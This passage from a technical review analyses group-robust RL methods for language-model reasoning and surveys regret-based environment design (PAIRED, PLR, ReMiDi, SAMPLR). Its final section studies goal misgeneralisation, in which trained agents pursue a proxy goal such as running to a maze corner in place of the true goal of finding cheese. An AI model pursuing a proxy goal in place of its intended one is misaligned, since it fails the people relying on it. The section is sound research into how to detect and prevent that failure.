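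Dividing each bin's loss by its share of the batch might explain the difference. Suppose bin 0 holds 45% of the batch and bin 7 holds 5%, with reward-based losses of 0.98 and 0.64. After division, these become 2.2 and 12.8, so bin 7 gets more weight because it is rare. If this is what happened, the weights depend partly on how many prompts each bin holds, not only on how badly the policy does on them. The paper does not specify which signal the experiments used, but the code repository it links to should show this.

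As evidence that the weights stay ahead of the policy's progress, Panaganti and colleagues compare the average bin number under the weights with that of the prompts. The difference is large and positive early in training, then shrinks, and for the largest model it ends slightly below zero. But fixed equal weights would give a similar pattern, because their average bin number is always 4.5, which is above the prompts' average while most prompts are unsolved and below it once most are in the top bins.

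Prompts moved to higher bins during training, which shows that the policies improved. At step 605, about 45% of prompts were still in bin 0 for the smallest model, whereas bin 0 was almost empty for the largest model by step 430. Any successful training, including ordinary GRPO, would move prompts upwards like this.

### Rollout-GDRO and its budget

Rollout-GDRO changes how many attempts, or rollouts, the policy makes at each prompt and keeps the weights unchanged. Every prompt in a bin gets the same number of rollouts, between 2 and 12. The average over the batch must be 4, so some prompts can get more only if others get fewer.

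Each bin has its own bandit algorithm, which learns how useful each number of rollouts is. At every step, a search picks the most probable combination of choices that meets the budget exactly. The bandits' losses also include a price μ for each rollout. After each step, the method updates this price:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + 0.05\,(n_{\text{used}} - 4),$$

where $n_{\text{used}}$ is the average number of rollouts per prompt in that step. Overspending raises the price and makes large numbers of rollouts less attractive. But if the search always meets the budget exactly, the bracket is zero and the price never changes, so the search does the work of enforcing the budget.

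The theory behind the method concerns noise in the policy gradient. Let $s_b$ be bin $b$'s share of the prompts, $n_b$ its number of rollouts per prompt, and $v_b$ the variance that a single rollout contributes. Averaging over $n_b$ rollouts reduces this variance to $v_b/n_b$, so the aim is to solve

$$\min_{n} \; \sum_b s_b \frac{v_b}{n_b} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_b s_b n_b = \bar n,$$

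where $\bar n$ is the average budget. With a price μ on the constraint, setting the derivative for $n_b$ to zero gives

$$-s_b\frac{v_b}{n_b^2} + \mu s_b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_b = \sqrt{\frac{v_b}{\mu}}.$$

The share $s_b$ cancels, because a larger bin benefits more from extra rollouts but also costs more in the same proportion. Choosing μ to meet the budget gives the square-root rule:

$$n_b = \bar n\, \frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j s_j \sqrt{v_j}}.$$

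If the reward is 0 or 1, two equally common bins with success rates of 50% and 5% have reward variances $v_b$ of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The square roots are 0.5 and 0.218, which average 0.359. Allocating a mean of 4 rollouts in proportion to these square roots gives the bins 4 × 0.5/0.359 = 5.6 and 4 × 0.218/0.359 = 2.4 rollouts. Compared with 4 rollouts for each bin, this lowers the average variance of the estimated success rates from 0.037 to 0.032, about 13%.

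The rule thus takes attempts away from the harder bin. A prompt at 5% has a 19% chance of giving a gradient with four rollouts, but only 14% with three and 10% with two. A bin at 95% has the same reward variance as one at 5% and would get the same 2.4 rollouts, so the rule treats a failing group the same as a nearly mastered one. It reduces noise in the average update, which is a different aim from helping the worst group. It also keeps impossible prompts from using up the budget by giving them the minimum number of rollouts.

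### How well the rule describes the method

Reward variance is only a proxy for the noise in a GRPO update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Panaganti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of a prompt's gradient falls at least as fast as $1/n_b$, but their bound for GRPO has the same constant for every bin. If the true variances were also equal, the square-root rule would give every bin four rollouts, so the argument for an uneven allocation depends on measured differences in variance.

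The main text also describes the method as maximising minus the GRPO loss, not as minimising variance. The appendix distinguishes the two, and according to it, the method in practice uses a signal such as the variance of rewards or advantages within a bin. Reward variance would fit the rule. The variance of normalised advantages would be less useful, because it is 1 for every prompt with mixed results, whether one or two of four rollouts succeed.

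To test the allocation, Panaganti and colleagues used training logs to estimate the noise in each bin and compared it with the noise expected from four rollouts per prompt. The estimated noise was 37%, 23% and 33% lower with the allocation for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models. The estimate for each bin divides the spread of a per-prompt signal by the square root of the number of rollouts. This spread includes differences between prompts, which more rollouts on the same prompt cannot reduce, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

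Some of the reported reallocations are impossible under the stated limits. At step 300, the 4B model reportedly used over 80% of its rollouts on bins 5 and above, which held less than 20% of the prompts. If all those prompts got the maximum of 12 rollouts, they would account for less than 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 of the average 4 rollouts per prompt, or 60%. The 80% figure makes sense if it sums each bin's average rollouts per prompt without weighting by the number of prompts in the bin. The paper also claims that some prompts get up to ten times as many rollouts as under a uniform allocation, but the maximum of 12 is only three times the uniform 4.

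### Results on Qwen3 models

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-Base, a family of open language models, on mathematics problems. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of science questions. The table shows pass@8 and each gain over GRPO, first in percentage points and then as a relative increase.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
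| 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% (+4.9 points, +9.7%) | 56.1% (+5.4 points, +10.6%) |
| 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% (+7.4 points, +13.1%) | 62.3% (+6.0 points, +10.6%) |
| 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% (+5.6 points, +9.0%) | 67.8% (+5.7 points, +9.2%) |

The 9–13% improvement in the abstract of *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven RL for LLM Reasoning* (the version listed for ICLR 2026) is therefore relative. The gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points.

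Average single-attempt accuracy over the six benchmark columns also rose, by 2.5 to 5.5 points depending on the model and method. The gains varied widely between benchmarks. Prompt-GDRO raised the 1.7B model's accuracy from 50.6% to 63.2% on MATH 500, but only from 14.56% to 14.61% on Minerva.

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, not the last. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance, especially for runs whose scores vary more. The size of this effect is hard to judge without learning curves for all the runs or repeated runs with different random seeds. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, the 1.7B model's gain from 5.4% to 6.9% with Prompt-GDRO amounts to seven more correct answers out of 480.

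The comparison holds the average number of training rollouts fixed, but the GDRO methods spend more time on other steps. For the 4B model, computing advantages and updating the adversary took 0.04 seconds per step with GRPO, 0.36 with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO. The paper lists four training rollouts per prompt but defines its bins by eight attempts, and it does not explain the discrepancy. If the classifier needed extra attempts, the GDRO methods would use even more computation than GRPO.

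Panaganti and colleagues call the work exploratory. They did not test the two methods together or separate the effects of the binning, smoothing and weighting. In preliminary tests, about six bins often worked best, but they do not consider this a firm result.

### Evidence on the worst group

The main results show better average performance, which is useful but does not establish that either method helps the worst group. For that, the only direct evidence is a small test of Prompt-GDRO on MATH, a set of competition problems:

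| Method | Success rate on the worst group, one attempt |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.9% |
| Group DRO with class-based groups | 37.7% |
| Prompt-GDRO | 39.6% |

Prompt-GDRO gained 5.7 points over GRPO, and the class-based version gained 3.8. The 1.9-point difference between them could easily be noise. If the worst group had 100 problems and the model attempted each once, the standard error would be about 5 points.

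The groups in this test are not the ten bins, because the weights under Prompt-GDRO were spread over about 24 groups, compared with about 12 for the class-based version. Panaganti and colleagues do not define the groups. MATH labels its problems by seven subjects and five difficulty levels, so the groups could be combinations of these. In that case, membership would be fixed, and the test would show that smoothed weights help with ordinary groups. The worst-group score of 39.6% could not be interpreted the same way if the groups were bins of success rate, because the worst bin's score depends on where its boundaries are.

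The theory also assumes fixed groups. The bound for Prompt-GDRO uses the standard game argument, which assumes that losses are convex in the parameters and that the grouping does not change. Panaganti and colleagues treat the bins as fixed within each step and acknowledge that they change between steps. They also say that neural policies do not meet the convexity assumption, and present the theorem as an idealised way to understand the method. The corresponding result for Rollout-GDRO holds both the policy and the bin shares fixed.

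Prompts can move between bins, so this bound does not guarantee progress on any fixed group of prompts across the whole of training. If a prompt spends 100 steps in bin 0 and then moves to bin 5, its later results count towards bin 5's average loss, and bin 0's average describes whatever prompts remain there.

No one seems to have independently replicated either method yet. To test the worst-group claim directly, researchers could group the prompts by the original model's success rate and keep those groups fixed for evaluation, even if training still used moving bins. They could then compare how much the initially hardest prompts improved under GRPO, Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO, using held-out problems of similar difficulty to check that the policy had not just memorised the answers.

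## Adversaries that choose training environments

Group DRO needs a list of groups, but nobody can list every building a robot might enter. A developer can often write a simulator that generates buildings from a few settings, such as where the walls and the exit go. An adversary can then search those settings for environments in which the current policy does badly, and the policy trains in them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

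A 10-by-10 grid where each square is either wall or floor allows about $10^{30}$ mazes. Even if each maze is a group, the bound for the exponential update would still be usable, because it depends on the number of groups $m$ only through $\sqrt{\log m}$. With losses between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.12 per round over 10,000 rounds. But the update needs the policy's loss on every maze in every round. Environment-design methods instead search for bad environments without checking them all, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

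### Regret instead of return

Let $J_e(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π in environment $e$. The policy's environment regret is the best achievable return there minus its own, and minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest environment regret is as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_e(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_e(\pi') - J_e(\pi), \qquad \min_\pi \max_e \mathrm{Reg}_e(\pi).$$

This is a return gap whose target is the best return that any policy could achieve in that environment.

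Suppose a policy earns 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 otherwise. It solves one maze 60% of the time. In a second maze, walls surround the exit.

| Maze | Best return | Policy's return | Environment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return keeps picking the impossible maze. This is the same unsolvable-group problem, except that the adversary can now build unsolvable groups itself. If the adversary instead maximises regret, it picks the solvable maze until the policy has mastered it.

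The best return in an environment does not depend on the policy being trained, so subtracting it changes only the adversary's choice of environment, not the policy's gradient in a given environment.

Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises maximum regret succeeds wherever success is possible, if some policy can do this and success is clearly better than failure. For example, if successes earn between 0.8 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.1, a policy that succeeds in every solvable environment has a regret of at most 0.2 in any environment. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it cannot be the minimax choice.

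### PAIRED and its second agent

The best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, in a method they call PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the policy that the developer wants, and the antagonist is there for comparison. Each round goes as follows:

1. The adversary, a third network, builds an environment.
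2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

In an impossible maze, the protagonist and the antagonist both score zero, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist scores higher there than in harder mazes. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

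If the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly do as well as they can against the protagonist, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, and it can cycle as described earlier.

The estimate also depends on how good the antagonist is. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the antagonist can be left without a learning signal, which makes the regret estimate poor. Training a fresh policy to solve each environment would give a better estimate, but the computation required limits how many environments a developer can check. Comparing the antagonist's maximum reward with the protagonist's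 average causes another error. If the reward in some environment is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agents do, the antagonist's best of five attempts is almost certainly 1 and the protagonist's average is about 0.5. The estimated regret is then about 0.5, even though neither agent could do better.

In the main experiment, agents that could see only their immediate surroundings had to find a goal in a grid. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and then the obstacles. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random placement (domain randomisation) and with the same adversary trained to minimise the agent's return. They then tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts by each of five trained agents.

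| Test maze | Random placement | Lowest-return adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

The percentages are rough because each method had five training runs, and PAIRED still failed most attempts. Even so, the results were good evidence in 2020 that the choice of adversary matters. A second test, with a simulated hopping robot, showed the problem with the lowest-return adversary more directly. Once that adversary could push the robot's joints at full strength, it drove the return to zero and kept it there for the rest of training.

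### Replaying useful levels

A network trained to build environments adapts slowly. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead generates levels (individual environments) at random and replays the useful ones. After each episode, it scores the level by how far the value network's predictions were from the actual returns. A level that the policy always fails scores low because the value network learns to predict the failure.

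The replay probability depends on the rank of a level's score, not its size. With three levels and the simplest setting, the weights are in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓, which gives probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. The method mixes these with a second distribution that favours levels it has not replayed for a long time. Like a sampling floor, this helps old scores get corrected.

Prediction error is not regret, so *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with two scores that approximate regret more closely. Let $V(s_t)$ be the network's prediction at step $t$, $\hat V_t$ the revised estimate after the episode ends, and $R_{\max}$ the highest return so far on that level.

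| Score | Average over the episode of |
|---|---|
| Original | $\lvert \hat V_t - V(s_t) \rvert$ |
| Positive value loss | $\max\{\hat V_t - V(s_t),\, 0\}$ |
| Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) | $R_{\max} - V(s_t)$ |

Positive value loss counts only the steps that went better than predicted. Its weakness is that $\hat V_t$ depends on the current policy, which may be far from the best. MaxMC removes that dependence by using the highest return achieved so far on the level. But until the policy first succeeds on a level, that return comes from a failed attempt, and the target returns in DRATS have the same flaw.

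Unlike PLR, robust PLR uses new random levels only to compute scores, not to update the policy. This discards training data, but if the replayed levels are those with the highest true regret, it guarantees that the policy at equilibrium has the lowest possible worst-case regret. If a fraction $1-p$ of the updates came from random levels, the worst-case regret could exceed this minimum by up to $2(1-p)$ times the range of returns. When half the updates come from random levels, this bound equals the whole range and is therefore uninformative.

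### How well the scores track regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two newer scores, MaxMC and positive value loss, in JaxNav, a simulator in which robots navigate by laser range readings. They scored 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. On solvable levels with a reward for reaching the goal, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good score should fall too. MaxMC rose slightly. Positive value loss was so noisy that levels the policy had already mastered often scored as high as those it could still learn from.

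They suspect that the value network is the cause, because a robot that sees little of the level cannot predict how well it will do. Suppose the network predicts a return of 0.6 both on a level the policy has mastered and on one it has never solved. The mastered level scores 0.4 on both positive value loss and MaxMC, while the unsolved one scores 0 and −0.6 respectively. The adversary would then prefer the mastered level, even though it has no regret.

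The evidence supports training on high-regret levels more than it supports the estimates of regret. Training worked well when Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by the failure rate $1-p$ and sampled only solvable ones. Without that restriction, the same score did poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels. The benefit therefore depended on knowing which levels were solvable, and developers often lack that information.

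Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, trains on levels with the highest $p(1-p)$. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found those on which each policy did worst, and ran the policy on them again so that bad luck in the first run would not count against it. Their method had the best worst-case results in single-robot JaxNav and two other grid environments, apart from the version that knew which levels were solvable. However, in a random environment $p(1-p)$ would favour tasks that the policy can only guess, as the average absolute advantage does. Rutherford and colleagues restrict $p(1-p)$ to deterministic tasks with a yes-or-no outcome.

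Researchers are still trying to improve estimates of regret. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting the next state to positive value loss. Its theorem gives a smaller bound on the estimation error when the new term has the right weight, but the proof relies on an upper bound for the part of regret that positive value loss misses. If that part is much smaller than the bound, the added term overshoots it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, did better in their experiments, and combining it with a new level generator helped most in large environments.

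### When the remaining regret cannot be reduced

Even perfect regret estimates can stop training too early. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the agent cannot tell them apart. It gets 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one, so it can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average. Environment regret compares the agent with a policy made for that particular maze, which would earn 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both mazes and no training can lower it.

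Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Regret on these is at most 0.9, so the adversary picks only the T-mazes. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze already has the lowest possible worst-case regret. It could learn the ordinary mazes without doing worse in the T-mazes, but it never trains on them. An adversary that maximises regret avoids impossible environments, but it can still choose environments where the agent lacks the information to do well.

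The proposed refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a series of games. In the first, the adversary picks the T-mazes and the policy learns to guess. The method then fixes the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those mazes. In the second game, the adversary must pick from the remaining environments, and the policy can change its behaviour only for sequences that cannot occur in the T-mazes. The process repeats until an adversary has picked every environment. Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy keeps its original worst-case guarantee, and that each new game can lower but never raise the worst regret on the environments not yet picked.

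The fixed behaviour can still reduce performance in other environments. If an ordinary maze begins with a corridor that looks exactly like a T-maze, the agent has to act there as it would in the T-maze, even if another action would be better.

The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this with several buffers of levels. It rejects a new level if everything the agent sees there could also have been seen in a level from an earlier buffer, and it updates the policy only on the parts of an episode that distinguish the level from those earlier ones. In one test, the agent must pull the one correct lever out of 64, for a reward of 1 or −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, which multiplies the reward by ten. An agent that guesses then earns −9.7 on average where 10 was possible, a regret of 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Robust PLR with exact regret trained almost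 entirely on hidden answers and did badly when the answer was visible. ReMiDi always chose correctly when the answer was visible, and both methods chose correctly about 1 time in 64 when it was hidden.

A test on simulated walking robots mixed ordinary walking with a guessing task. Afterwards, ReMiDi's return on walking was 257 for the four-legged Ant, compared with −50 for robust PLR. ReMiDi's return was also much higher than robust PLR's for the other three robots.

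Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy can remove. They say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because those benchmarks used imperfect regret estimates. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires information about which observations are possible in which environments. Outside small simulations, a developer would probably have to learn this from data.

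### Hidden facts and distorted frequencies

An adversary can also distort the probabilities a policy learns. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. Its example is an autonomous car that cannot see black ice. If half the roads in training are icy, the car learns to drive slowly in all weather, although real roads are rarely icy.

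In one of their tests, an agent crosses several rooms and then has to eat either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and earns a reward of 3. The banana is correct in the other 30% and earns 10. The wrong fruit earns nothing, and the agent cannot tell which is correct. Always choosing the banana is better, because it earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 on average, while always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

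If a curriculum raises the share of apple levels to 80%, the apple earns 2.4 in training and the banana 2.0. The agent learns to choose the apple and loses 0.9 per episode once deployed. A regret-maximising adversary can cause the same shift. While the agent always picks the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the adversary shows it apple levels. Once the agent switches to the apple, its regret on banana levels is 10, so the adversary shows it banana levels instead.

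Stopping the oscillation would not solve the problem. If the agent picks the banana with probability $b$, its regret is $3b$ on apple levels and $10(1-b)$ on banana levels. The maximum of the two is minimised at $b = 10/13$, or 77%. This policy earns 2.79 at the true frequencies, still short of 3.0. Minimax regret is sensible when the frequencies are unknown, but here the developer knows them and the objective does not use them.

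The distortion matters only for facts that the agent cannot work out before it acts. If a sign in the last room named the correct fruit, the best choice would be the same whatever the frequencies in training.

The simplest correction is to let the curriculum control the number of rooms but to draw the correct fruit from its true frequencies. This worked best in the fruit test. Random levels gave an average return of about 1.0, because the agent struggled to get through the rooms, and robust PLR did even worse. For the car, however, the same correction would mean training on ice as rarely as ice occurs.

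Their second method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At every step:

1. It computes how likely each hidden fact is, given the true frequencies and everything the agent has observed in the episode.
2. It draws a possible current state from those probabilities.
3. It simulates the agent's chosen action from that state.
4. It trains the agent on the simulated reward and next state instead of the real ones.

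The episode itself continues on the icy road, so the agent encounters the situations that ice causes, but it learns the value of each action under realistic odds of ice. If the car has just skidded several times, more ice is likelier, so caution is correct.

The test used simulated Formula 1 tracks. During training, ice covered about 6% of a track on average. The table shows average returns over ten runs.

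| Ice on the test track | Random tracks | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, true ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR handled heavy ice much better than the other methods and performed almost as well as they did at ordinary levels. Robust PLR did worst because it trained on less ice than random sampling would have provided. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks allow higher returns, so the car can fall further short of the best return on them. The distortion can therefore make a policy too optimistic as well as too cautious.

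These results are a best case for the correction, because SAMPLR had a second, perfect simulator that it could reset to any state and was given the exact frequency of ice. Beukman and colleagues add that SAMPLR assumes the curriculum still includes every environment that can occur, an assumption that fails if the adversary picks only levels with irreducible regret.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to run to the corner instead. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in nearly all of training, but they lead to different behaviour when the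 cheese is somewhere else.

The definition of a distinguishing level compares a true goal with a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. In training, a small fraction α of levels are $C$-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger fraction β are $C$-distinguishing.

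Imperfect training is modelled as accepting any policy within ε of the best value of the training objective. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best return in deployment. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training with ε = 0.01 cannot rule it out.

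Under minimax regret, the adversary can put all the probability on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and the same mouse then has a regret of up to 1. The policy sees the whole level in this setting, so some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels in the space, including the deployment mixture.

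The contrast is uneven because getting within ε of the best on every level is much harder than getting within ε on average. The first theorem shows that a misgeneralising policy is acceptable, but not that training will find it. If the agent cannot see the whole level, the second guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. The reward also has to be correct in the rare levels, which a developer may have checked least.

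The experiments used three grid worlds:

- Cheese in the Corner is the example above.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time on them.

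Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested on distinguishing levels only. They compared random sampling with robust PLR and with ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to the levels it replays. Both regret-based methods either calculated regret exactly or estimated it as the highest return seen on the level minus the policy's latest average return.

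Under random sampling, the policy needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the true goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer, it learned the proxy goal instead, scoring well on that goal and badly on the true one. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The adversaries usually replayed distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have drawn them. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds, even at a proportion of 1 in 100,000.

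Regret-based training still failed in two kinds of case, one of which was when distinguishing levels were very rare. Robust PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn. ACCEL had the same limit in the main experiments because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL could learn the true goal even if the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the adversary can reach distinguishing levels.

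The other failure was in Keys and Chests with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the policy rarely gets a high return on them by chance. The highest recorded return then stays well below the maximum possible, so the estimate misses most of the regret. ACCEL was affected more than robust PLR, apparently because its edits optimise the mistaken estimates further. The problem disappeared with exact regret, but calculating that involved solving each level with a graph algorithm, and few real tasks have an equivalent algorithm.
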